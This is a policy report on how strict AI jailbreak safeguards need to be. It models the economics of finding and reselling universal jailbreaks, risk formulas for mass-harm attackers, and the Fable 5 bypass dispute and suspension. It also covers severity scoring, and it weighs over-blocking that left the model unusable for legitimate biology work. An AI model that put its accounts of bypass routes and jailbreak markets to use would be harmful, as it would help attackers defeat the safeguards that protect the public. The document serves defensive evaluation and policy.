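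Other attackers look for models that their owners have left open to the internet. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, reports that the security company Symantec set up a decoy and recorded more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed settings. One group tried to make the decoy run an entire hacking campaign. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes another decoy, which an internet scanning service found within three hours. In a month, the decoy received over 113,000 requests, 23 per cent of them aimed at AI systems.

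An attacker using hijacked access pays nothing for queries, and any ban applies to the victim's account. After a ban, the attacker has to find another way in, and they also risk prosecution for the theft. Developers can limit the damage by capping spending on each key and watching for sudden changes in how a customer uses the model. Neither measure helps when the hijacked model is open-weight and runs on the victim's own server.

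### What British investigators saw in late 2026

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's explanation that attackers were using widely available hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These frameworks let an AI model plan and carry out an attack using a set of hacking tools. Security professionals originally built them to test their clients' defences.

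The NCSC found that these attacks were fast, persistent and cheap, but exploited no new kinds of weakness. They were also easy to detect, though it warned that later frameworks might be stealthier. This fits an earlier NCSC forecast that most groups other than highly capable states would adapt commercial and open-source models rather than develop their own.

The report is good evidence that attackers can cause harm without jailbreaking the best-protected models themselves. Low prices alone could explain their choice, so the report does not show that safeguards drove them away. Resold access, unlike an open-weight model, still passes through the developer's systems, where better identity checks and detection can stop it.

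### Do substitutes make strict thresholds pointless?

If attackers can always go elsewhere, strict safeguards may only inconvenience legitimate users. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* argues that guardrails will fail in the long term because people will be able to get harmful advice from smaller, cheaper open-source models, including some that run on their own computers. For text-based fraud, the AI Security Institute's results suggest this has largely happened already.

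The main reply is that the strongest closed models can do things the substitutes cannot do yet. In one comparison of hacking skills, the AI Security Institute found that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. In its 2025 tests, the gap had been six to ten months. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.3 months, the rate used earlier for hoarded jailbreaks, a closed model with a five-month lead can handle tasks about 2.2 times as long, and one with a ten-month lead can handle tasks five times as long.

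The lead may have grown again since then. The Institute cautioned that its comparison did not predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test the Institute had built. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". Nobody yet knows how long open-weight models will take to do the same.

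Even a short lead gives defenders time. If a new model can find software flaws that no open-weight model can, safeguards that hold for five months let companies repair many of those flaws before attackers can find them with a free tool. The benefit is temporary for each model, but it recurs with each new one as long as the lead lasts. Brown and colleagues add that a provider's service can be worth attacking even if the attacker has an identical copy of the model, because the provider might run it 100 times faster or connect it to tools and data that the attacker lacks.

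Whether a strict threshold is worthwhile therefore depends on the task. A developer can find out by testing its own model and the best unguarded model on the same tasks, and repeating the comparison whenever a stronger open-weight model is released. Suppose attackers complete 70 per cent of a set of tasks with the developer's model, and a new release raises the share they complete with the best unguarded model (r_weak) from 10 to 60 per cent. The uplift falls from 60 percentage points to 10, so safeguards for those tasks prevent much less harm.

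A gap of 10 points can still matter for a long project. If an attack has five steps, each with an independent 70 per cent chance of success and no retries, it succeeds about 17 per cent of the time. At 60 per cent per step, it succeeds about 8 per cent of the time. Forcing the attacker to use the slightly weaker model would more than halve the chance of success, so a developer should compare models on whole projects as well as on single questions.

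## Setting the threshold, with a worked example

Comparing a model with the best unguarded alternative shows a developer which tasks need protection, but not how strong the protection must be. To set the strength, the developer has to combine the red team's measurements with an estimate of what attackers will spend, and allow for shared jailbreaks, substitutes and error.

### The procedure

1. Name the harm and the attackers. Each harm needs its own threshold and its own attacker model.
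2. Choose the unit, which should be whatever the attacker runs out of first. Dollars suit a seller, who weighs the search cost against sales. Hours suit someone planning a single attack, who may lose patience before running out of money.
3. Measure the search cost for the cheapest attack available to that attacker, including labour and replacement accounts.
4. Estimate what the attacker is willing to spend. For criminals who want money, the break-even condition sets the upper limit. For people seeking mass harm, the limit is their budget or the time they can give to the project.
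5. Correct for sharing and substitutes. If the finder can resell a jailbreak, compare the search cost with what all the buyers together would pay. Count only what the jailbreak adds to the best alternative.
6. Add a margin for uncertainty. Repeat the calculation with plausible high and low values, and base the requirement on the more dangerous end.
7. State the requirement in a few sentences, with the conditions under which it expires.

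The people who estimate attackers' spending should not know the measured search cost. Otherwise they may drift towards assumptions that let the model pass.

Correcting for substitutes can also narrow what the safeguards have to block. Anthropic aims to stop its Fable 5 model from finding software flaws that other widely available models would miss. It is less concerned about flaws those models can already find, although, as a precaution, its classifiers still block many requests to find them.

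### An illustrative example: reselling a jailbreak for fraud

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer tests its fraud safeguards on 100 harmful requests, with up to 20 attempts at each. The attack succeeds on 2 per cent of the requests, which is below the developer's limit of 5 per cent, so the model passes.

After release, a criminal spends $800 on a search and finds a universal jailbreak. It works for seven days, during which the criminal sells it to 50 buyers at $60 each. Revenue is $3,000 and profit is $2,200. That profit is a good reason to search again, so a market can form even though the model passed its test.

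The test was accurate but far too small to represent this seller. At 2 cents an attempt, it cost at most $40 in usage fees, a twentieth of what the seller spent. It also didn't account for buyers sharing the cost of a search. A forum novice who would spend no more than $300 on a search would never start one that costs $800, but 50 buyers splitting the cost would pay $16 each. Under the labels that Timm and colleagues use, a search cost of $800 counts as moderate protection.

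The seller's profit is:

buyers × price − search cost

The seller loses money if the search costs more than $3,000, if fewer than 14 people buy, or if the developer blocks the jailbreak before the seller recovers the $800. With sales spread evenly over the week, the seller takes in about $429 a day and recovers the $800 in 1.9 days. The table changes one quantity at a time, except that a change in the jailbreak's lifetime also changes the number of buyers, because sales continue at the same daily rate until the jailbreak stops working.

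| Quantity | Starting value | Profit if halved | Profit if doubled | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 50 | $700 | $5,200 | About 13 |
| Lifetime | 7 days | $700 | $5,200 | 1.9 days |
| Search cost | $800 | $2,600 | $1,400 | $3,000 |

Halving the number of buyers or the lifetime hurts the seller more than doubling the search cost does. Lifetime probably matters even more than the table suggests, because buyers will pay less for a jailbreak they expect to stop working sooner. Suppose the price falls from $60 in proportion to the lifetime. At 3.5 days, 25 buyers pay $30 each, and the $750 total no longer covers the search. Revenue is then proportional to the square of the lifetime, so the seller breaks even at 3.6 days instead of 1.9.

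The developer could therefore end this business by blocking jailbreaks about twice as fast, or by making them nearly four times as expensive to find. Faster blocking is often the better choice because it doesn't have to make the safeguards stricter for everyone else, but it works only if the fix also covers close variants of the jailbreak. A seller who can get around the fix with $100 of extra work would still make $650 in 3.5 days.

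Substitutes can make selling a jailbreak unprofitable even if the safeguards don't change. Suppose each buyer runs a scheme that earns $300 a week. Because sales are spread over the week, the average buyer gets 3.5 days of use, worth $150 if the scheme cannot run without the jailbreak. If buyers could earn 80 per cent as much with a free open-weight model, the jailbreak would add only $30 each, and 50 buyers would pay at most $1,500 in total. If they could earn 90 per cent as much, they would pay at most $750, which is less than the cost of the search.

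#### From the calculation to a requirement

The number of buyers is the least certain input. One criminal AI service whose code leaked in 2026 had about 200 paying customers, so 200 is a reasonable high value. At $60 each, they would pay $12,000 a week, and the search would be unprofitable only if it cost more than that. If jailbreaks lasted only two days, and sales and prices each fell in proportion, revenue would be about $980.

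The developer could then require that finding a universal jailbreak for fraud cost a moderately skilled seller at least $12,000, or at least $1,000 if jailbreaks and their variants last no more than two days on average. The requirement expires after six months, or sooner if the developer releases a more capable model, a resale service gains more than 200 paying customers, or new tools make searching much cheaper.

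With a search cost of $800, the example model fails both versions. The developer can keep the 20-attempt test as a quick check for sudden weaknesses, but should not use it to decide whether to release the model.

A new model should trigger a reassessment even if the safeguards have not changed and nobody has reported a jailbreak. As *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues, some attackers may be saving their best jailbreaks for a model that is worth more to them.

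### A safety case for single-event harms

For attackers who want to kill as many people as possible, Clymer and colleagues ask how much of an attacker's time the safeguards use up and how many attackers give up before they can succeed. A break-even calculation doesn't apply to someone with that goal. The attacker they model is a novice with less than $30,000.

The developer begins with the risk if it never releases the model:

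annual risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a success. p(t) is the chance of success for an attacker who keeps going for time t, and f(t) is the distribution of those times across attackers. The integral is therefore the average chance of success over all attackers.

Next, the developer repeats the calculation for the model without safeguards. The number of attempts and the attackers' persistence stay the same, but p(t) rises faster because the model speeds up the work. Experts estimate the new curve from tests of the model's dangerous capabilities. (The paper's printed equation for the risk without the model uses this faster curve, apparently by mistake, since its definitions call for the slower one.)

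The red team then measures E(r), the time it takes to get r harmful requests past the safeguards. Constant bans would interrupt this work, so red-teamers keep their accounts, and the developer adds a time penalty whenever the system would have banned them. To determine the size of the penalty, a separate team tries to get past the identity checks.

If an attacker with an unguarded model makes Q requests a month, r requests take r/Q months. With safeguards, the attacker needs E(r) months more to reach the same point:

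p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The developer puts this slower curve into the risk formula and subtracts the risk without the model. The difference is the uplift, which must stay below the threshold T.

#### The calculation with numbers

Clymer and colleagues leave the number of attempts and the chances of success to expert judgement, so the inputs below are invented. In this example, twenty novices make an attempt each year, and for each month of useful work with the model, an attacker spends two more months getting past safeguards. Three months of effort therefore produces as much progress as one month with an unguarded model.

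| Time before giving up | Attempts a year | Chance of success without the model | With the unguarded model | With the guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 14 | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 5 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 9 months | 1 | 1% | 20% | 2% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.015 | 0.328 | 0.030 |

Suppose a successful attack kills 1,000 people on average and T is 50 expected deaths a year. Without the model, the expected toll is 15 deaths a year. Releasing it without safeguards would raise this to 328, an uplift of 313. With safeguards, the toll would be 30 and the uplift 15, so the developer can release the model with them.

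Nearly all the benefit comes from attackers running out of patience. The safeguards use up the time attackers are willing to spend, so most quit before getting far. The calculation assumes that safeguards don't change how long each attacker is willing to try. In reality, repeated refusals might make some people give up sooner, while partial success might keep others going.

The result depends heavily on the few who persist longest. Doubling the number of people who quit after a month would not change it, because none of them would succeed with or without the guarded model. But if five people a year kept going for nine months instead of one, the uplift would rise from 15 to 55 deaths and the model would fail.

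The equation also needs a lower limit of zero uplift, because a sensible attacker would stop using a model that reduced their chance of success. If the safeguards made the work take nine times as long, the nine-month attacker would have a 0.2 per cent chance with the model and a 1 per cent chance without it. Without the limit, the equation would then imply that releasing the model saves lives.

### When someone publishes a universal jailbreak

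A published universal jailbreak removes the delay for everyone at once. If the developer in the example never blocked it, the uplift would rise from 15 deaths a year to 313, about 21 times as high.

The increase takes time, because attackers still have to do the rest of the work. Clymer and colleagues simulate this by placing each attacker at the point on the faster curve that matches their progress so far. In the example, an attacker three months into an attempt has a 0.2 per cent chance of success, the same as someone who has used an unguarded model for one month. With the jailbreak, this attacker needs two more months to reach a 2 per cent chance, instead of six with the safeguards intact.

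In the paper's simulation, risk passes the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. The developer promises to correct the problem within one month of identifying it, by improving the safeguards or restricting access. That leaves about two months to identify the jailbreak. A jailbreak that circulates privately for longer than that could push risk over the threshold even if the developer then responds within a month.

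The three-month figure also depends on the assumption that publishing a jailbreak does not change how many people make an attempt. A widely shared jailbreak could well attract some people who would not otherwise have tried. If the number of attempts tripled, the eventual uplift in the example would be 939 deaths a year instead of 313, and risk would reach the limit sooner. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a one-month response is too slow for any harm that a jailbreak makes possible within days.

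The hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours, which should normally end a published jailbreak soon after it appears. To imitate this, the red team's system patches itself after every three successful requests, because experts judged that a novice cannot use more than three answers a day. That may be optimistic, because an attacker who knows that a jailbreak will soon stop working could ask 50 questions in one evening and save the answers. The attacker would still lack help with problems that came up later, so a short-lived jailbreak is worth less than lasting access, but probably more than three answers.

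### How reliable the estimates are

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate numbers of this kind for nine types of cyberattack. For one type, nine security experts gave estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. The experts disagreed much more about how much AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about how much it would change the chance of success. They also disagreed more about more capable AI systems, for which a threshold matters most.

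Murray and colleagues also had language models play the part of experts. The models' estimates of probabilities were close to the human experts', but their estimates of quantities were often lower. The models' estimates were also less uncertain, so a developer who used them to save time could get a narrower range without knowing any more about attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now.

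For single-event harms, the least well-known input is f(t), the distribution of how long people persist. Nobody has observed enough would-be mass killers using AI to tell whether one or five a year would keep trying for nine months, and in the example that difference determines whether the model passes. An estimate of rare catastrophes may go uncorrected until one happens. The fraud calculation also has weak inputs, but a developer can check some of them within weeks by watching prices and advertisements and recording how long jailbreaks last.

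#### Why a best guess can be too low

A single figure such as 15 deaths a year does not show how wide the plausible range is. Suppose 15 is the middle estimate, but the number of attempts and the damage per success could each be ten times higher or lower. If the two errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 95 per cent range for the uplift runs from less than one death a year to about 390.

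The average over that range is about 60, because the very high outcomes raise it more than the very low ones reduce it. T is a limit on expected harm, so the average is the right figure to compare with it. The model therefore fails, because its average is above the limit of 50, even though it would pass on the middle estimate.

Clymer and colleagues ask experts for expected values, which are averages, but an expert asked for one may well give their best guess instead. Asking for ranges is safer. Murray and colleagues do this, then run a simulation that draws values from each expert's ranges, so the final estimate reflects the uncertainty in every input.

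Choosing a cautious value for every input causes the opposite problem. If experts double four inputs that are multiplied together, the estimate rises 16-fold, from 15 deaths to 240. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. A developer can avoid this by using realistic input ranges and adding one explicit safety margin at the end.

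Uncertain numbers can still help experts find where they disagree, which Murray and colleagues give as a reason to publish their figures. Two experts who argue about whether a model is "safe enough" may get nowhere, but if they discover that they differ only on how many people persist for nine months, they know what evidence to look for.

### What stricter safeguards cost legitimate users

A developer could meet almost any threshold by blocking more requests, but some of those requests would come from people with honest purposes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers unlocks requests that aren't very dangerous.

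Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. After someone reported a way round the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

The safeguards restricted legitimate use more in biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions redirected to a less capable one. Waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. An update in August 2026 reduced diverted biology requests by about 85 per cent, but Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

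*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports independent tests in which the safeguards' diversions lowered Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent. Most users would probably notice a much smaller drop, since few of them work on graduate-level science.

Users and testers can measure this drawback only if they know when a safeguard has taken effect. Anthropic at first hid some of Fable 5's restrictions on AI development work. It later told Fortune (2026) that hiding them had been the wrong trade-off, apologised and made them visible.

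A threshold should therefore come with a limit on wrongly blocked requests. Suppose that in the fraud example a stricter classifier would end the resale business but also block 0.5 per cent of 10 million harmless requests a week. If each blocked request costs its user 50 cents in lost time, the total is $25,000 a week. The 50 buyers take an average of $150 each from their victims before the jailbreak stops working, or $7,500 in total. The stricter classifier would do more damage than the fraud it prevents, so the developer should try faster blocking first.

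In the weapons example, by contrast, the same comparison favours the safeguards. They prevent nearly 300 expected deaths a year and cost legitimate users $25,000 a week, or $1.3 million a year. A much higher cost could still be justified, though that cost would have to include the value of any medical research the safeguards delay.

Developers and governments can also reduce risk without blocking anything. The AI Security Institute mentions, for example, protecting critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. In the formula, such measures reduce D or the chance of success. If better emergency preparation halved the deaths from each attack, the uplift would also halve, from 15 deaths a year to 7.5.

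### The case for a minimum bar instead

With inputs this uncertain, a developer might do better to skip the modelling and adopt a simple rule. Timm and colleagues argue that working out how strong safeguards need to be is complex, but a minimum is much easier to define, because a model should at least have the defences that other developers already use against widely available attacks. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is such a rule, and it requires no estimate of how many attackers exist, what they earn or when they give up. It also relies on comparing developers, and FAR.AI's ranking of models proved more stable than its cost estimates.

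A rule that lists the attacks a model must withstand also leaves less room for convenient assumptions. A developer whose model fails a calculated threshold can revise the number of attackers until the model passes. A list of attacks is harder to dispute, and an outside tester can run the same list. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer only 25 per cent for proof that its safeguards will meet its thresholds, because the developer's policy leaves the decision for an internal advisory group to make later.

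However, a minimum bar doesn't measure how much harm remains once a model has passed. The model in the fraud example could withstand every attack on a list and still have a universal jailbreak that a seller can find another way for $800. A bar based on current practice will also be too low if the whole industry has neglected the same weakness. Once the list is public, developers can train against it without becoming much better at stopping other attacks.

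A developer can use both methods, starting with the minimum bar for every release. Failing it is reason enough to delay, because defences that others have already described can fix the problem. For volume harms, a break-even calculation is also worth doing, because it needs only a few inputs and the developer can correct them as evidence comes in.

For single-event harms, the calculation is most useful when the whole plausible range falls on one side of the limit. If the range runs from 1 to 390 deaths a year and the limit is 50, the estimate alone cannot justify a general release. The developer could offer the model only to verified users while strengthening the safeguards or gathering better evidence on the inputs that most affect the result.

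## Judging a jailbreak found after release

After release, anyone with an account can attack the model, which gives the developer much of the evidence it lacked before. Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a public bug bounty on very similar safeguards drew about 1,000 hours of attempts. If a model has 100 million users and one in 100,000 spends an hour a week trying to jailbreak it, the public spends 1,000 hours on this every week. By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak cannot rule out a rate of one per 333 hours. At that rate, the public would find three a week.

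The public also has more freedom than most testers. Participants in the bounty could not automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. People outside a test can keep trying for months, and when someone posts a partial result, others can build on it.

### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few vetted organisations. It offered Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers that passed risky requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes how testers attacked the safeguards against hacking before the launch.

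| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions, then some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable complete attack |
| Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one fairly simple task |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting an earlier jailbreak, about five more on another technique | One serious task and several simpler ones, but no universal jailbreak |
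| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | None |
| Anthropic's automated red-teamer | Up to 400 turns per task | 5 per cent of tasks completed |

Participants in the public bounty and most of the outside companies attacked Opus 4.8 with nearly the same safeguards, so their results are indirect evidence about Fable 5. The Institute tested the launch version, but warned that the hours it spent did not measure the safeguards' robustness, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

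Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Three experts working eight hours a day for five days would cost $12,000 at $100 an hour each. A seller of criminal services would probably spend no more than $3,000 on one search, but a well-funded team could easily afford $12,000.

#### A disputed bypass

Shortly after Fable 5 came out on 9 June, a prominent jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got round its restrictions and posted screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It added that talking the model out of its own refusals does not disable the classifiers, which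 run separately.

A screenshot of a jailbreak rarely shows which safeguard failed or whether the answer was useful, and both matter when setting a threshold. Anthropic's logs are the best evidence of which model wrote an answer, but outsiders cannot inspect them.

#### Eighteen days of export controls

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not give details of the national security concern. The company could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

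The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and obtained several software vulnerabilities and code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration code.

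Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak should not cause the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension*). Anthropic believed that if the government applied that standard to every company, it would essentially halt the release of new leading models.

The comparison with other models is strong evidence that these answers gave attackers little, but weaker evidence about how much further the technique could have been developed. The AI Security Institute had needed only two more days to extend its own jailbreak from single answers to parts of longer attacks, so a government that saw an early bypass had some reason to worry about the next version. It is unclear whether officials reasoned this way. Most of the public account of the Amazon report comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest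 in showing that its findings were minor.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained its stricter classifier to block the reported technique. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ended the licence requirement for both models in a letter of 30 June, which Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. Fable 5 returned the next day.

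The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic's own list of these commitments includes giving the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and notifying it of significant jailbreaks.

### Anthropic's severity scale

The dispute was hard to settle because developers and governments had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that it was working on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The levels run from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four criteria determine a jailbreak's level.

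Capability gain, or uplift, is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. A jailbreak gets the top score if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, and if misuse would have severe consequences. The score is lower if only some of the answers are correct and only an expert can tell which. A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated 0 overall, however easy or widespread it is.

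Breadth is the number of targets, tasks or types of attack a technique works for. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0, and a universal jailbreak would score high.

Ease of weaponisation measures how much effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack. Capability gain, a separate measure, concerns hacking skill. A jailbreak that needs many retries therefore scores low on ease of weaponisation, even if its eventual output would impress an expert.

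Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the maximum score, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets zero. This is the closest the scale comes to measuring how widely a jailbreak has spread, but it does not count how many people are using it.

Anthropic adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. Reasons for raising it include one extremely dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that is worse when combined with others. Adding scores makes sense on this kind of scale because, if each extra point stands for a severalfold increase, adding points is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities, as the formulas for expected harm do.

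A jailbreak's severity rating depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, this would have been a severe jailbreak. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output would be rated 0.

### The score used by 0DIN

0DIN, which pays bounties for jailbreaks, rates them from 0 to 10. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives the formula:

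score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of developers whose models the jailbreak works on, and BM is the share of models it works on. RT is the share of forbidden subjects it can be used for, and FD is the average quality of the answers. A jailbreak that works on three of five developers' models, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an average answer quality of 80 per cent, scores 6.95.

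| Question | Anthropic's scale | 0DIN's score |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the attacker gain? | Gain over widely available tools and models | Quality of the answers, with no comparison |
| How broad is it? | Range of hacking tasks and targets | Share of subjects |
| How easy is it to use? | Skill and effort needed for an attack | Not scored |
| How easily can others get it? | Scored | Not scored |
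| Does it work on other companies' models? | Not scored | Share of developers and models |

0DIN's formula suits a buyer comparing techniques across the industry. Unlike Anthropic's scale, it accounts for the fact that when a jailbreak works on many companies' models, one company's patch only sends attackers to the others. But it can rank jailbreaks in the wrong order for a developer. With the same five developers and ten models, a jailbreak that works perfectly on every subject, but only on the most capable model, scores 6.65, lower than the 6.95 in 0DIN's example.

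A jailbreak that worked everywhere but produced worthless answers would still score 7. 0DIN limits this problem by accepting a submission only if it reaches 70 per cent on a standard test, or 80 per cent on the test for copyrighted text. It also requires a jailbreak to work on at least one model from a company other than xAI, Mistral or Cohere, whose models it considers too prone to breaking their own rules.

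#### Weaknesses of the severity scale

Anthropic acknowledges that any scoring method will be imperfect, and has asked for criticism. One objection is that the discoverability criterion gives no points to a jailbreak that an attacker spends months finding and then keeps secret. In SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, Maor, who traced the seller called Trim, says that safeguards are "speed bumps rather than barricades" and are unlikely to stop attackers with enough time, resources and motivation. Those attackers could find such a jailbreak, so assessors should give the criterion little weight for single-event harms.

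The scale also covers only hacking. A similar scale for fraud would need to count users, because a jailbreak that helps a little with each of 10,000 scams can do more damage than one that helps a lot with ten.

A developer that rates jailbreaks of its own model has an incentive to choose comparisons that make the capability gain look small. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, so it would probably be rated 0. An outside assessor should choose the comparison models, preferably before anyone knows the result.

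### Signals that should reopen a threshold

A developer can use a severity rating to judge how urgent one jailbreak is. Wider changes determine whether the threshold itself is still right, and the developer should decide in advance which of them will trigger a review.

A fall in the time or money needed to find a jailbreak is the most direct signal, but single searches vary too much to reveal it. If the chance of success is the same in every hour and nothing has changed, a second search will take no more than a quarter as long as the first in one case out of five. With five searches before and five after, the total time would fall to a third or less by chance only about once in 20. Developers should therefore repeat the same test several times, with testers of similar skill.

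The developer should start a review as soon as a universal jailbreak is published, because anyone who can read it can then use it with almost no searching of their own. The developer should first confirm that the jailbreak works on the current version and that the answers come from the protected model. It should also ask how it missed the jailbreak. If an attacker found it with far less effort than the developer assumed when setting the threshold, patching that one technique doesn't correct the assumption.

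Faster automated search can make unchanged safeguards less effective. Anthropic's automated red-teamer, built from a version of Opus 4.7, completed 57 per cent of tasks against Opus 4.8's default safeguards, compared with 5 per cent against Fable 5. A developer can rerun such a test on an unchanged target whenever a stronger attacking model appears. Outsiders can also search on a large scale. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used hundreds of thousands of automated attempts to test Fable 5 and two other Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests.

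If a more capable model is released behind the same safeguards, a jailbreak becomes more valuable, so attackers have reason to search for longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, explains that the company chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking, although it also began to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code. It kept the same biological safeguards as for Fable 5. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that the AI Security Institute was left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model for the first time. If so, the company had less outside evidence just when jailbreaks had become more valuable to attackers.

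Some changes justify a lower threshold. Shortly before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic predicted that other companies could release models of similar ability with fewer protections within six to 12 months. Once they do, a jailbreak of Fable 5 will give attackers less that they can't get elsewhere, and some of its restrictions may no longer justify the burden they place on legitimate users.

### Black-market prices as a measure

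Hughes and colleagues, the Cambridge researchers who studied cybercrime forums, suggest that prices could show how well safeguards work. If jailbreaks become harder to find, sellers should charge more for them or for the output they make possible. Prices are attractive evidence because they come from attackers and because a developer can collect them every week without running a test.

Jailbreak prices also depend on things other than safeguards. A seller who spends $3,000 on a search can recover it from 50 buyers at $60 each or from 200 at $15. A fall in price from $60 to $15 could therefore mean that four times as many people are buying, while the safeguards are as strong as before. The price may also rise because a new model is more useful to criminals.

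Fraud also lowers prices, and many advertised services involve no jailbreak. Subscriptions often include the model's usage fees, so cheaper stolen access can lower the price of a service even as jailbreaks become harder to find. Prices also fall when jailbreaks stop working sooner, so a developer that patches faster could mistake the lower price for a sign of weaker safeguards. When safeguards are very strong, sales may stop, leaving no price to observe.

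A developer can correct for some of this by tracking the same product over time and recording its lifetime, its number of buyers and the price of an unguarded alternative. Test purchases would show whether the product works, but they give money to criminals and may be illegal. Prices are still useful mainly for fraud and routine hacking, because help with biological weapons has too few buyers to form a market.

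The price a developer has to pay for jailbreaks is easier to interpret, because the developer can check each jailbreak it buys. Anthropic's private bounty on Fable 5 produced no successful jailbreak, and the company continued it with hourly pay, partly to keep participants engaged. This suggests that skilled people no longer thought the prize was worth the expected work. However, honest researchers may have better-paid alternatives than criminals do, so a prize too small to attract researchers could still be enough for an attacker.

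### Patch, restrict, ban, withdraw or accept

Patching is usually the best response to a jailbreak that a classifier can recognise, because it stops every user of the technique and leaves the model available. But a patch takes time, can miss close variants, and can block more requests from honest users. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic plans to begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms their severity, and to refine them later. A crude fix that blocks too much is easier to justify if it stays in place for days rather than months.

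Restricting access makes sense when a dangerous capability has few legitimate users and the developer can identify them. Anthropic blocks penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a client's systems with permission, until it can better confirm who is asking. A developer could similarly limit one capability to verified customers while it works on a patch. This would most affect small companies and independent researchers, who may struggle to prove who they are.

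Account bans are quick and affect few people, so they suit a jailbreak that only a handful of users have. They do little once the jailbreak is public, or when replacement accounts cost less than a dollar. Bans also depend on records. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and admits that this policy has a real downside with customers. Investigators may want to watch the accounts briefly before banning anyone, to learn how far the technique has spread, but only if waiting would allow little harm.

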